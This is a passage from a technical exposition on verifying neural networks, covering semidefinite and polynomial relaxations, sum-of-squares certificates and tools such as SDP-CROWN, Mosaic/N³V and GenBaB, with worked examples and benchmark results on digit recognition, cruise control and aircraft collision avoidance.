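The two roots cannot both take their largest value of 2, because Z1 + Z2 ≤ 4. The bound is still above the true maximum, but its error is less than half of the triangle's.

The semidefinite relaxation is exact for N on the unit disc. The neurons h1 = max(x1, 0) and h2 = max(−x1, 0) satisfy h1 + h2 ≤ √X1, where X1 is the entry for x1², and likewise h3 + h4 ≤ √X2. The disc constraint becomes X1 + X2 ≤ 1, so y is at most √2, which settles Query B without any split.

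The difference can grow with the size of the network. Raghunathan and colleagues bound the sum of the outputs of a layer of m ReLUs with d inputs between −1 and 1 and random weights of −1 or 1. At the input 0, the triangle relaxation allows each ReLU an output of d/2, so its bound is at least m · d/2. The semidefinite bound is, with high probability, at most a constant times m√d + d√m. When m = d, the ratio of the triangle bound to the semidefinite bound grows like √d.

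### Farkas multipliers and sums of squares

Both relaxations yield proofs that one can check without trusting the solver. By Farkas' lemma, if a list of linear inequalities has no solution, we can multiply each inequality by some nonnegative number and add the results to get a contradiction such as 0 ≤ −1. For Query A, the inequalities are h1 ≤ (x1 + 1)/2, h2 ≤ (1 − x1)/2 and the same two for h3, h4 and x2. Multiplying each by 1 and adding them gives y ≤ 2, which contradicts y > 2. A verifier that splits into cases needs one such list of multipliers for every case where its search ends.

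For polynomial constraints, the multipliers can be polynomials too. In the quadrant where y = x1 + x2, the earlier algebraic proof of y² ≤ 2 becomes the identity

2 − (x1 + x2)² = 2(1 − x1² − x2²) + (x1 − x2)².

Expanding the right side gives 2 − 2x1² − 2x2² + x1² − 2x1 · x2 + x2², which equals the left side. The first term on the right is nonnegative on the disc, and the second is a square, so the left side is nonnegative there.

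A similar identity in the network's own variables covers all quadrants. Let E be the sum of h1² − x1 · h1, h2² + x1 · h2, h3² − x2 · h3 and h4² + x2 · h4. All four expressions are 0 in the network, by the polynomial form of the ReLU. Then

2 − y² = 2(1 − x1² − x2²) + 2(x1 − h1 + h2)² + 2(x2 − h3 + h4)² + (h1 + h2 − h3 − h4)² − 4E.

This identity holds for all 16 activation patterns and has only integer coefficients.

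The general theorem behind such proofs is the Positivstellensatz, which plays the role of Farkas' lemma for polynomials. If a list of polynomial constraints has no real solution, one can write −1 as a sum of three parts:

- a sum of squares
- products of the inequalities' left sides (written as g ≥ 0), each multiplied by a sum of squares
- the equations' left sides (written as h = 0), each multiplied by any polynomial

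At a solution, the first two parts would be nonnegative and the third would be 0, so the total could not be −1. *Sparse Polynomial Optimisation for Neural Network Verification* (Newton and Papachristodoulou, 2022) uses a variant of this condition to find the smallest output bound that has such a proof.

A polynomial can be nonnegative everywhere without being a sum of squares. Motzkin's polynomial a⁴b² + a²b⁴ − 3a²b² + 1 is the best-known example. A proof may therefore require multipliers of high degree.

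Another difficulty is that semidefinite solvers return decimals, so the two sides of the identity agree only approximately. We then have to round the coefficients to fractions that make the identity exact, which is easier when the bound has some slack. For Query B, we can prove y ≤ 99/70 ≈ 1.4143, which is below 1.42, using the square (1.4(h1 + h2) − 1)² and similar terms with rational coefficients. Proving y ≤ √2 in this way would need irrational coefficients. The identity for 2 − y² avoids them by bounding y² instead of y.

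### Higher orders and their cost

The relaxation above is the first level of the Lasserre hierarchy. At order ω, the matrix contains the products of all monomials of degree up to ω, and the proofs may use polynomials of degree up to 2ω. Raising the order never makes the bound worse. Azuma, Kim and Yamashita (2026) note in *Order-2 Tightness of Block-Sparse SOS Relaxations for One-Layer ReLU Network Verification* that the bounds converge to the true maximum as ω increases if the allowed points form a closed, bounded set and the constraints satisfy a technical condition. Adding a redundant bound on the sum of all squared variables ensures this condition.

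With n variables, the matrix has C(n + ω, ω) rows.

| Network | Variables | Rows at order 1 | Rows at order 2 | Rows at order 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N, 2 inputs and 4 ReLUs | 6 | 7 | 28 | 84 |
| 2 inputs, 8 layers of 8 neurons | 66 | 67 | 2,278 | 52,394 |
| 784 inputs, 500 ReLUs | 1,284 | 1,285 | 826,255 | 354,463,395 |

Storing the order-2 matrix for the last network in double precision takes about 2.7 terabytes, even if one uses its symmetry to store only half of it.

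Newton and Papachristodoulou reduce this computation by using the network's layered structure. Each constraint on a neuron involves only its own layer and the one before it, so they can replace the large matrix with several smaller ones, each for two neighbouring layers, that agree on the entries they share. For the second network in the table, each pair of neighbouring hidden layers has 16 variables, so its matrix has 153 rows at order 2, compared with 2,278 for the large matrix.

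Splitting the matrix helps most with deep, narrow networks. For an image network with 784 inputs and layers of 200, 100 and 50 ReLUs, splitting only reduces the largest matrix at order 1 from 1,135 rows to 985, because one matrix must still cover the inputs and the first layer.

Azuma and colleagues ask when order 2 already gives the exact maximum. They consider networks with one hidden layer and inputs from a box, and they prove exactness if the following conditions hold, together with one on the output being maximised:

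- Each undecided ReLU shares inputs with at most one other.
- The shared inputs affect both ReLUs through the same weighted sum, apart from a constant factor.
- Each ReLU's private inputs can make it active or inactive whatever the values of the shared inputs.

The proof combines exact certificates for single ReLUs with Farkas' lemma. N on the box violates the third condition, because h1 and h2 share their only input. The theorem does not cover ordinary fully connected layers for the same reason, since all neurons in such a layer share the same inputs.

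### Experiments from 2018 and 2022

Raghunathan and colleagues tested the order-1 relaxation on three networks that recognise handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. Every pixel could change by up to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Two networks had 500 hidden ReLUs each. The first was trained to keep a gradient bound small, and the second to keep a bound from a linear relaxation small. The third had layers of 200, 100 and 50 ReLUs and was trained with adversarial examples. The table gives the share of 1,000 test images that each method failed to certify. The first row is the share on which a gradient-based search caused an error, so no sound method can go below it.

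| Method | Trained for gradient bound | Trained for linear relaxation | Trained on adversarial examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors that the search found | 15% | 18% | 9% |
| Semidefinite relaxation | 20% | 20% | 18% |
| Triangle relaxation | 97% | 22% | 100% |
| Gradient bound | 35% | 93% | not applicable |

The triangle relaxation works only on the network trained for it. In that network, a typical image leaves 20 percent of the ReLUs undecided, compared with 75 percent in the first network. The semidefinite relaxation works on all three networks, but it took about 25 minutes per image, while the linear program took 5. Without bounds on the inner values, the semidefinite relaxation failed to certify more than 90 percent of the images.

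Newton and Papachristodoulou compared their method with DeepSDP, an earlier semidefinite verifier for ReLU networks, on small networks with random weights. They raised the number of layers or neurons until the computation took more than 1,000 seconds. With multipliers of the lowest degree, their method handled larger networks than DeepSDP and gave equally accurate bounds. Quadratic multipliers gave nearly exact bounds for a ReLU network with eight layers of eight neurons, but made the method scale worse than DeepSDP.

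They also treat sigmoids, which polynomial arithmetic cannot define, by enclosing them. The simplest enclosure of h = σ(z) is

(h − 0.5) · (0.25z + 0.5 − h) ≥ 0.

At z = 4, the single inequality allows every h from 0.5 to 1.5, although σ(4) is about 0.98. Two such inequalities, placed to follow the curve's bend, give much tighter bounds. With them, the method found tight output bounds for a random network with ten layers of 50 sigmoids. However, this network's outputs were almost constant, so it is probably easier to bound than a trained one.

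### Bound propagation with semidefinite offsets

Most leading verifiers use bound propagation instead of a general solver. They replace each activation with linear lower and upper bounds, such as the edges of the triangle, and pass these bounds through the network one layer at a time. This is much faster than solving a linear program, and a verifier can repeat it after every split. But for inputs in a Euclidean ball, the method computes its bounds over the surrounding box, which approximates the ball poorly in high dimensions.

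Chiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SDP-CROWN*, keep the linear bounds but use a semidefinite relaxation to calculate their constant terms. On the unit disc, the triangle gives

max(x1, 0) + max(x2, 0) ≤ (x1 + x2)/2 + 1.

Their bound has the same slope but replaces the constant 1 with √2/2 ≈ 0.707. For n neurons on a ball around 0, the constant falls from n/2 to √n/2, and they prove that no smaller constant is valid for this slope.

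The new bound also settles Query B. We apply it to (x1, x2) and to (−x1, −x2), then add the results. The slopes cancel, leaving y ≤ √2. Rounding 0.707… up to 0.708 gives y ≤ 1.416, which is below the threshold of 1.42. The verifier doesn't have to solve a semidefinite program, because Chiu and colleagues derived a formula for the constant in advance. The formula contains one adjustable number per layer. Any positive values give a valid bound, so the verifier can stop adjusting them at any time.

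They tested the method on the first 200 test images of MNIST and CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs. The table shows four of their nine networks, with the share of images that each method certified and its average time. The second column gives an upper limit on that share, found by searching for counterexamples. α-CROWN is bound propagation without splits, and GCP-CROWN adds splits and further linear constraints. The norm product multiplies together the largest factor by which each layer can stretch a distance.

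| Network | Upper limit | α-CROWN | GCP-CROWN | Norm product | SDP-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 54% | 1.5% (1.2 s) | 41% (173 s) | 29% (0.02 s) | 32.5% (2.5 s) |
| MNIST, ConvSmall | 84.5% | 0% (17 s) | 19.5% (248 s) | 77.5% (0.1 s) | 81.5% (12 s) |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-C | 47% | 24.5% (5.8 s) | 35.5% (96 s) | 36.5% (0.2 s) | 42.5% (10 s) |
| CIFAR-10, ConvLarge | 72.5% | 2.5% (47 s) | 6% (286 s) | 47.5% (1.2 s) | 63.5% (73 s) |

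On the smallest network, splitting was more effective than the new bound. A full semidefinite relaxation did better than both, certifying 53 percent of images, one percentage point below the upper limit, but it took about 18 minutes per image and was too slow for the other networks. On ConvLarge, which has about 65,000 neurons, even the norm product certified far more images than splitting. Chiu and colleagues had retrained all the networks to have a small norm product, which favours that method.

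These results concern only Euclidean balls. If every pixel may change independently, the allowed inputs form a box, so there is no ball to approximate. Chiu and colleagues cite a result that linear bounds are essentially optimal for each neuron in this case. Semidefinite relaxations can still be tighter because they use relations between neurons, as in the two-neuron example, but the improvement has to be worth a running time that grows roughly with the cube of the number of neurons.

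### Semidefinite verifiers in 2026

Researchers have tried several ways to reduce the computation that semidefinite relaxations require. *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026) lists a solver that needs less memory because it uses only first derivatives, and a method that adds inequalities only where the current solution violates them most. Chiu and colleagues nevertheless put the practical limit of full semidefinite relaxations at about 10,000 neurons.

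*Fast SDP certification of neural networks* (Boyer, Rambour and colleagues, 2026) starts from a relaxation that combines several of these improvements. This relaxation has one matrix for each pair of neighbouring layers and includes the upper edge of the triangle, which corrects the looseness for intervals not centred at 0. It also multiplies pairs of linear inequalities. For example, z1 ≤ u1 and z2 ≤ u2 give (u1 − z1) · (u2 − z2) ≥ 0, which is a linear constraint on the matrix entries.

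Earlier methods solve one semidefinite program for every class that an image could be mistaken for, so an image from a dataset with 1,000 classes requires 999 of them. Boyer and colleagues solve just one. They introduce a variable βj for each wrong class j, which is 1 for the class with the highest score and 0 for the others, and minimise

score of the correct class − (sum of βj · score of class j).

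If the minimum is at least 0, no wrong class can score higher than the correct one. The new products βj · score fit into the matrix for the last layers. In the relaxation, however, the βj can take fractional values, so Boyer and colleagues add further inequalities to tighten the bound. They also remove neurons whose phase is already known, and classes whose highest possible score is below the lowest possible score of another wrong class. They report that the single program makes certification considerably faster.

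### Relaxing a nonlinear property

In the methods so far, the semidefinite matrix covers the whole network. If only the property contains products, a much smaller matrix is enough. *Verification of Non-Linear Specifications for Neural Networks* (Qin, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2019) uses the triangle relaxation for the ReLUs and a separate convex relaxation for the property. It calls a property F(x, y) ≤ 0 convex-relaxable if one can efficiently compute a convex set that contains all triples (x, y, F(x, y)). The verifier maximises the third component subject to both relaxations, and the property holds if the maximum is at most 0.

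Their first example is a network that predicts the motion of a pendulum with friction. From the horizontal position, the height and the angular velocity, it predicts the same three values one time step later. The pendulum loses energy, so the predicted state should not have more energy than the current one. For mass m, length l, height h and angular velocity ω, the energy is

m · g · h + ½ · m · l² · ω²,

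where g is the acceleration due to gravity. The property is therefore quadratic in the inputs and outputs. Its matrix has seven rows, one for the number 1 and one for each of the six values, regardless of the network's size.

Because the network has only three inputs, Qin and colleagues could compare the relaxation with a search over a grid of 239,000 points. For small changes to the state (a radius of 0.02), the grid search found no violation around 73.98 percent of the test states, and the relaxation certified 70.00 percent. At a radius of 0.06, the gap grew to 22.05 percentage points. The search takes about ten times as long as the relaxation and checks only the grid points, so its percentages are upper limits on the share of test states with no violation nearby.

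They trained a second network without a penalty for violating energy conservation. At a radius of 0.06, the relaxation certified 64.16 percent of the states for the first network and 34.53 percent for the second. The first figure is hard to reconcile with the gap above, which implies at most about 52 percent for the same network. Over 200 predicted steps, the pendulum came to rest in the first network's predictions, as a real one would, but kept swinging in the second's.

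The second property concerns the meaning of labels. Mistaking a truck for a ship is less serious than mistaking it for a frog. Let dj be the distance in meaning between the correct label and label j, and pj the probability that the network assigns to label j. The property requires the sum of all dj · pj to be at most 0.23. The probabilities come from softmax, and multiplying by softmax's denominator removes the division:

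sum of e^(yj) · (dj − 0.23) ≤ 0.

Each exponential lies below the straight line that joins its values at the two ends of yj's range. This line as an upper bound and the curve as a lower bound enclose a convex set. On CIFAR-10, the relaxation certified almost every image for which a gradient search found no violation. With pixel changes of up to 6/255, the share of images certified and the share with no violation found differed by less than 0.9 percentage points.

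In the third example, a system reads two handwritten digits and adds them. The property requires the expected error in the sum to be at most 1, and its formula multiplies the probabilities for the first digit by those for the second. For pixel changes of up to 2/255, the gap between the percentage of images certified and the percentage with no known violation was below 1.5 points, but at 6/255 it was about 13 points. Qin and colleagues suspect that the products of probabilities make the relaxation looser.

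### Polynomial bounds on activations

Bound propagation can also use polynomials in place of straight lines. BERN-NN, a tool that Fatnassi, Khedr, Yamamoto and Shoukry presented in 2023, does this with Bernstein polynomials. For a ReLU on [−1, 1], the Bernstein polynomial of degree 2 is

(z + 1)²/4.

The parabola (z + 1)²/4 is never below the ReLU, because (z + 1)²/4 − z = (z − 1)²/4 is a square. At z = 0 its value is 1/4, half of what the triangle allows. For N it gives h1 + h2 ≤ (x1² + 1)/2 and the same bound in x2 for h3 + h4, so y is at most 1.5 on the unit disc. This improves on the triangle's bound of 2 but does not settle Query B. The parabola (z + 0.7)²/2.8, which is also never below the ReLU but touches it at z = 0.7 instead of z = 1, lowers the bound on y to 99/70 and settles the query.

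A verifier still has to find the range of the resulting polynomial. On the interval [0, 1], any polynomial of degree n in t is a weighted average of n + 1 numbers, its Bernstein coefficients, with weights that depend on t. The polynomial's values therefore lie between the smallest and the largest coefficient. For t² − t the coefficients are 0, −1/2 and 0, which gives bounds of −1/2 and 0. The true range is from −1/4 to 0, and splitting the interval brings the bounds closer to it.

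The amount of computation depends mainly on the number of inputs. Applying a quadratic bound in each of L layers gives a polynomial of degree 2^L, unless the verifier replaces intermediate polynomials with simpler ones. A polynomial of degree d in each of n inputs has (d + 1)^n coefficients. After two layers the degree is 4, so there are 5^n coefficients, which is 125 for a controller with three inputs and almost 10 million for one with ten.

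## Checking polynomial properties with linear verifiers

Most neural network verifiers accept only linear queries, which they answer quickly. If a property contains products of variables, one can replace them with linear expressions before calling the verifier, or use the verifier to narrow the search and a polynomial solver to handle the products.

### Bounding a product on a box

Suppose that w = x · y, and that x and y both lie between 0 and 1. The products x · y, (1 − x) · (1 − y), x · (1 − y) and (1 − x) · y are then all nonnegative. Expanding them gives four linear inequalities:

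w ≥ 0, w ≥ x + y − 1, w ≤ x, w ≤ y.

They form the McCormick envelope, the smallest convex set that contains the graph of the product on this square. For general bounds l ≤ x ≤ u and l′ ≤ y ≤ u′, the same calculation gives

- w ≥ l′ · x + l · y − l · l′ and w ≥ u′ · x + u · y − u · u′
- w ≤ l′ · x + u · y − u · l′ and w ≤ u′ · x + l · y − l · u′

At the centre of the unit square, w can be anything from 0 to 1/2, while the true product is 1/4. The error there is up to 1/4 in either direction, and smaller everywhere else. If we cut the square into four quarters, the old centre becomes a corner of each quarter, where the envelope is exact. The largest errors are now at the centres of the quarters. At (1/4, 1/4), for example, w can be anything from 0 to 1/8 and the true product is 1/16, so the error is up to 1/16.

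| Squares | Side | Largest error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1/4 |
| 4 | 1/2 | 1/16 |
| 16 | 1/4 | 1/64 |
| 4,096 | 1/64 | 1/16,384 |

On any rectangle, the largest error is a quarter of the area. Cutting the rectangle into four equal vertical strips therefore reduces the largest error as much as cutting it into four quarters, so it is enough to split one of the two factors. This helps when x is a network input and y an output, because a verifier can split an input just by changing its bounds.

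For a square p = x², the envelope consists of the tangents at both ends of the interval and the straight line that joins the ends. In Query B, which asks whether N can exceed 1.42 on the unit disc, the disc becomes p1 + p2 ≤ 1, as in incremental linearisation. Splitting both inputs at 0 fixes all four ReLUs. In the quadrant where both inputs are nonnegative, the search continues as follows:

1. On the whole quadrant, the tangents at 0 and 1 allow x1 = x2 = 0.75 with p1 = p2 = 0.5, so y can be 1.5.
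2. After a split of both inputs at 1/2, y is at most 1.375 in three of the four squares. The fourth, where both inputs are at least 1/2, still allows 1.5.
3. After a split of this square at 3/4, the tangent p ≥ 1.5 · x − 0.5625 applies to both inputs in all four parts. Adding the two tangents gives y ≤ 2.125/1.5 ≈ 1.4167, which is below 1.42.

Seven squares settle this quadrant, and by symmetry 28 settle the query.

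If the solver returns a false witness, branch and bound splits the problem and tries again. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) describes this method as the state of the art in verification. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) explains that splitting a piecewise linear neuron, such as a ReLU, leaves one set of linear constraints for each segment, so its error disappears. A product still has some error after a split, though less than before.

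### Moving the property into the network

The designers of the power-flow benchmark ml4acopf moved nonlinear terms from the property into extra layers of the network. If ReLUs approximate these terms, a linear verifier can handle the result. For a polynomial property it is enough to approximate squares, because

x · y = ((x + y)² − x² − y²)/2.

ReLU layers can approximate a square very accurately. Yarotsky's construction, from *Error bounds for approximations with deep ReLU networks* (2016), starts with the hat function

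g(x) = 2x − 4 · ReLU(x − 1/2),

which rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1/2 and falls back to 0 at x = 1. Applying g repeatedly gives sawtooth functions: g1 = g has one tooth, g2(x) = g(g(x)) has two, and each further application doubles the number. The approximation of x² on [0, 1] is

fm(x) = x − g1(x)/4 − g2(x)/16 − … − gm(x)/4^m.

It equals x² at all multiples of 2^(−m) and is a straight line between them. For x = 0.3 it gives:

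| m | gm(0.3) | fm(0.3) | Error at 0.3 | Largest error on [0, 1] |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.0625 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.0156 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.09375 | 0.00375 | 0.0039 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.090625 | 0.000625 | 0.00098 |

Each additional layer divides the largest error by four, so the error is at most 4^(−(m+1)). The bounds in *Error Analysis of Deep Learning* (2026) imply that a network of depth 11 with at most five neurons per layer can bring the error below one millionth.

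For inputs between −a and a, a² · fm(|x|/a) approximates x², with the error multiplied by a². For a car with speeds up to 40 metres per second, six hats give v² to within 0.1. If the car brakes at 3 metres per second squared, this error changes the calculated braking distance by less than 2 centimetres. *Deep Neural Network Approximation Theory* (2019) uses the approximation of the square to approximate products, general polynomials and sinusoidal functions, so a ReLU network could even include a power-flow equation with angles.

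The construction is compact for the same reason that folding gave short descriptions of the disc. With m hats, it divides the interval into 2^m pieces but adds only m undecided ReLUs. Under the triangle relaxation, however, each hat can output anything from 0 to its correct value. If they all output 0, fm(x) is x, the same upper bound that the envelope gives on [0, 1]. To get a better bound, the verifier has to split on the new ReLUs and search the pieces.

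### Adding the error to the threshold

The function fm is never below x². Let ε = 4^(−(m+1)) be its largest error. On [−1, 1], *On the optimal approximation of Sobolev and Besov functions using deep ReLU* (2024) gives the bounds

0 ≤ fm(|x|) − x² ≤ ε.

To remain sound, the new query must allow every counterexample to the original property. The direction of the correction depends on where the approximation appears:

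- Suppose the property requires F ≤ c and the true value F can exceed the computed value by up to e. The verifier has to prove that the computed value is at most c − e.
- Suppose the allowed inputs satisfy G ≤ d and the computed value can exceed G by up to e. The new constraint has to be that the computed value is at most d + e.

In Query B, the disc becomes the larger set fm(|x1|) + fm(|x2|) ≤ 1 + 2ε. Without the 2ε, this constraint would exclude part of the disc. The proof succeeds with three hats per input, because the larger set then lies inside a disc of squared radius 1.0078 and y is at most 1.4197. With two hats, the proof fails because y can reach 1.425.

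For a product with x and y between −1 and 1, the sum x + y can reach 2, so its square has an error of up to 4ε. Let P be the value that the formula for x · y above gives with approximate squares. Then

P − 2ε ≤ x · y ≤ P + ε.

To prove x · y ≤ c, the verifier therefore has to show P ≤ c − ε, and to prove x · y ≥ c, it has to show P ≥ c + 2ε. The identity x · y = ((x + y)² − (x − y)²)/4 is slightly better, since it needs only two squares and its error is at most ε in either direction. If one product is a factor in another, its error is multiplied by the other factor, and the correction has to include this multiplied error.

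### Properties from a safety proof

The earlier braking-distance condition covers a single decision. A car is safe only if every decision is safe, and each decision's effect depends on how the car moves. Teuber and colleagues therefore prove safety in differential dynamic logic (dL), a logic for programs that combine discrete decisions with differential equations, and derive the network's property from that proof. The theorem prover KeYmaera X implements dL.

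*Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (Prebet, Teuber and Platzer, 2025) explains the method with a car whose position p must stay positive. The controller chooses a velocity v at least once every T seconds.

1. Write a control envelope, which is a rule that says which decisions are allowed. Here it allows every v with p + T · v > 0.
2. Prove in dL that a car that follows this rule never leaves the safe area. The proof is by induction. The condition p > 0 is an invariant: if it holds when the controller decides, it still holds at the next decision.
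3. Use the tool ModelPlex to turn the envelope into a formula about the controller's inputs and outputs, called a monitor.
4. Ask a verifier whether the network can violate the monitor in a state where the invariant holds. The query is p > 0 and p + T · v ≤ 0, where v is the network's output for p.

If the query is unsatisfiable, the network always follows the rule, so the proof from step 2 applies to it. The car is therefore safe on trips of any length, even though the verifier checked only one decision. Teuber and colleagues call this method VerSAILLE.

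The main example is adaptive cruise control. Let p be the distance to the car in front, v the relative velocity (negative when the cars approach each other), B the strongest braking and T the time until the next decision. The invariant is p > 0 and 2B · p ≥ v², which means that braking can still prevent a crash. The car may keep its current speed until the next decision if 2B · (p + T · v) > v². With B = 100, T = 0.1, p = 5 and v = −25, the invariant holds because 1,000 is more than 625. The second condition fails because 500 is less than 625, so the network has to brake.

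The full monitor has a separate case for each kind of decision, so it mixes quadratic inequalities with many uses of "and" and "or". But the verifiers Teuber and colleagues wanted to use accept only linear queries of a fixed form.

VerSAILLE's theory also covers sigmoid networks, but the resulting queries may be undecidable. The guarantee applies to a mathematical model of the car in which the network computes with real numbers. *Of Good Demons and Bad Angels* (2025) extends the approach to controllers that use fixed-point arithmetic.

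### How Mosaic decides the query

Mosaic is Teuber and colleagues' algorithm for these queries. It accepts polynomial constraints in any combination of "and", "or" and "not", as long as every input and output has a known range. The network must be piecewise linear.

1. **Add linear bounds.** Mosaic keeps each polynomial constraint and adds linear conditions that imply it or follow from it. With B = 100 and v between 0 and 100, for example, p ≥ v²/200 holds whenever v ≤ 50 and p ≥ 12.5, or v > 50 and p ≥ 50. Mosaic adds this implication to the query, which does not change the query's solutions.
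2. **Divide the inputs into tiles.** A Boolean search chooses which linear input constraints are true. Each choice defines a polyhedron of inputs, or tile. Mosaic then finds all compatible combinations of the other linear constraints and joins them with "or". Two tiles never overlap, since some constraint is true on one and false on the other.
3. **Call the linear verifier.** It checks every tile without the polynomial constraints. If it finds no counterexample, the tile is safe. Otherwise it lists all regions of the tile that contain one, and on each region the network is a single affine map.
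4. **Remove false alarms.** On each region, Mosaic replaces the outputs with the affine map and gives the original polynomial constraints to an SMT solver. If they have no solution, Mosaic discards the region. If they have one, it is a genuine counterexample.

Suppose that step 1 of Query B replaces the disc with just the box [−1, 1]². The linear verifier then reports four regions where N exceeds 1.42, one in each quadrant. For the quadrant with nonnegative inputs, the SMT solver receives x1² + x2² ≤ 1 and x1 + x2 > 1.42, which have no solution. The other three quadrants give the same problem up to signs, so solving four two-variable problems decides the query, however loose the linear bounds are. In Query C, which asks for y² ≥ 2 on the disc, the last step finds the exact witness x1 = x2 = √2/2.

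Mosaic is sound because steps 1 and 2 preserve the query's solutions and step 3 only drops constraints, so no counterexample gets lost. It is complete because there are finitely many tiles and activation patterns, and an algorithm for polynomial arithmetic can decide the query on every region. The linear bounds affect only the running time. Step 4 would not work for a sigmoid network, because no region has an affine map to substitute.

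As in the earlier CAD example, the problems passed to the SMT solver contain only the input variables. For M constraints, N ReLUs and I inputs, Teuber and colleagues give a worst-case running time of about 2^(M + N + 2^I). Applying cylindrical algebraic decomposition to the whole network would take about 2^(M + 2^(N + I)). With 256 ReLUs and two inputs, 2^I is 4 and 2^(N + I) is a 78-digit number.

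The tiles also save work in step 3. The linear verifier used here, nnenum, computes all outputs the network can produce from a set of inputs, so when the same inputs appear with several unsafe sets of outputs, Mosaic combines them into one call. For one aircraft network described below, expanding the formula could give 39 trillion combinations. Most of these are arithmetically contradictory, and Mosaic checks the remaining 66,700 in 19,000 calls.

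### Results on cruise control and collision avoidance

Teuber and colleagues implemented Mosaic for ReLU networks in a tool called N³V. They trained two cruise-control networks, one with two layers of 64 ReLUs and one with four such layers. Using N³V, they found that the larger network produced unsafe actions on about 3 percent of its inputs. They retrained it twice, starting some of the training runs in the unsafe regions. The retrained network was safe except at very small distances (at most 0.08), where an emergency brake can take over.

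General SMT solvers had 12 hours to decide the same queries:

| Solver | Larger network (unsafe) | After retraining (safe outside the excluded region) |
|---|---|---|
| N³V | counterexample, 87 s | proof, 124 s |
| Z3 | unknown, 510 s | unknown, 1,793 s |
| Z3++ | unknown, 2,550 s | unknown, 2,269 s |
| cvc5, MathSAT, dReal | timeout | timeout |
| Mathematica | out of memory | out of memory |

N³V itself uses Z3 to remove false alarms, so its advantage comes from giving Z3 small problems. The table covers only two queries, which the tool's developers chose. But in both queries, products of variables appear only in the property, and the general solvers still could not handle 256 ReLUs.

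Finer linear bounds did not always make verification faster. On the larger network, N³V took 228 seconds without the added bounds, 87 with the coarsest, 300 with finer ones and 139 with the finest. Teuber and colleagues suspect that finer bounds create more tiles, and that their method of simplifying the bounds sometimes loosens them.

They also tried tools that follow the car and its controller forward in time. Only NNV proved anything, taking 711 seconds to show that the car is safe for 0.1 seconds from 0.009 percent of the states. These tools had a harder task, though, because they do not start from a safety proof in dL.

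The largest case study concerns networks that advise pilots to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. Each has six layers of 45 ReLUs, and there is a separate network for each previous advice. The safety proof came from earlier work on collision avoidance. For an intruder in level flight, N³V reached these results:

| Previous advice | Result | Time | Unsafe regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not climb | safe | 21 min | none |
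| Do not descend | safe | 17 min | none |
| Six kinds of advice to climb or descend | all unsafe | 3.7 to 5.5 h each | 5,259 to 49,428 each |

In one counterexample, the network first advises a climb and then a descent, and the aircraft come dangerously close six seconds later. For "do not climb", linear bounds alone gave false alarms, so the proof needed the SMT solver. The analysis left out the advice "clear of conflict". When the intruder was also climbing or descending, N³V found counterexamples for the two safe networks as well.

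### Controllers that did not crash in simulation

Teuber and colleagues also trained a network to steer an airship around obstacles in changing wind. It did not crash in 30,000 simulated steps, but N³V found unsafe actions in large parts of the input space. The simulation showed no crashes because it drew the wind at random, and the dangerous sequences of gusts were extremely unlikely. The SMT solver had only four seconds per region, which made the check incomplete in practice. Of the regions that N³V listed as potentially unsafe within 4.1 hours, it confirmed 72 with concrete counterexamples.

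In 2025, Prebet and colleagues applied the method to a car on a single-lane highway. When the controlled car is behind another, their invariant requires that it would stop at least a car's length behind the other, even if it braked at its weakest guaranteed rate and the car in front braked at the strongest. For example, if both cars drive at 30 metres per second, the controlled car needs 150 metres to stop at 3 metres per second squared, and the car in front needs 90 metres at 5 metres per second squared. The distance between them must therefore be at least 60 metres plus the length of a car.

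The network has two layers of 256 ReLUs and chooses between braking, keeping its speed and accelerating. It had no crashes in 1,000 simulations. The verifier, now called NCubeV, took 3.6 hours and found 14,917 regions where the network can violate the monitor. A violation does not always lead to a crash, because the monitor may forbid some safe decisions. Prebet and colleagues therefore simulated trajectories from these regions and found 538 crashes.

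They trace the difference to the simulator, where other cars rarely or never brake, whereas the specification allows the car in front to brake as hard as it can. The network therefore had little opportunity to learn how to respond to such braking. The polynomial query revealed this because it covered every state that the specification allows.

### Convex constraints in PEREGRiNN

Some products need no linear approximation. *PEREGRiNN* (Khedr, Ferlez and Shoukry, 2020) describes a verifier for ReLU networks whose queries can contain constraints h(x, y) ≤ 0, where h is any convex function of the inputs and outputs. Once the verifier has chosen the phase of every ReLU, the remaining problem is convex, and a convex solver can decide it up to a small numerical tolerance.

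Before that point, PEREGRiNN works with a relaxation in which a ReLU's output may be larger than it should be. The convex solver minimises these excesses, with weights that push them towards the earliest undecided layer. PEREGRiNN then splits on the neuron with the largest excess in that layer, because that neuron is furthest from behaving like a real ReLU.

Query B fits this form because the disc is convex, and Euclidean robustness fits for the same reason. In the cruise-control query, the invariant 2B · p ≥ v² describes a convex set, but the negated monitor does not. For a car that keeps its speed, a violation means 2B · (p + T · v) ≤ v², and these points lie outside a parabola. The quadratic Lyapunov condition from earlier also does not fit, because its negated requirement contains the square of the control value with the wrong sign for convexity.

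Khedr and colleagues tested PEREGRiNN only on robustness in the maximum norm, using digit-recognition networks with 512 to 1,536 ReLUs. It was on average 1.25 to 1.85 times as fast as four other verifiers and proved 20 to 65 percent more properties. These robustness queries are linear, so the results do not show how well the method handles curved constraints.

### Branching on products in α,β-CROWN

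Bound propagation can treat a product as one more operation in the network. *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (Shi, Jin and colleagues, 2024) does this in GenBaB, part of the verifier α,β-CROWN. GenBaB joins the network and the property into a single graph of operations whose output must be positive. For example, x + y − 1 is a valid linear lower bound for x · y on the unit square, and x is a valid upper bound.

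If the resulting bound on the output is too loose, GenBaB splits the range of a value that enters a nonlinear operation. It has to choose both the value and the point at which to split:

- To choose the value, it estimates how much each split would improve the final bound. For this it reuses linear bounds from the first pass, so it does not have to propagate new bounds through the whole network for every candidate.
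- To choose the point, it minimises the total area between the lower and upper bounds on the two sides. A ReLU's best point is 0. For x² it is the middle of the interval, because the area grows with the cube of the width. For the sine, the middle can be a poor choice. GenBaB calculates good points in advance and stores them in a table, which took between 49 seconds and 13 minutes per model.

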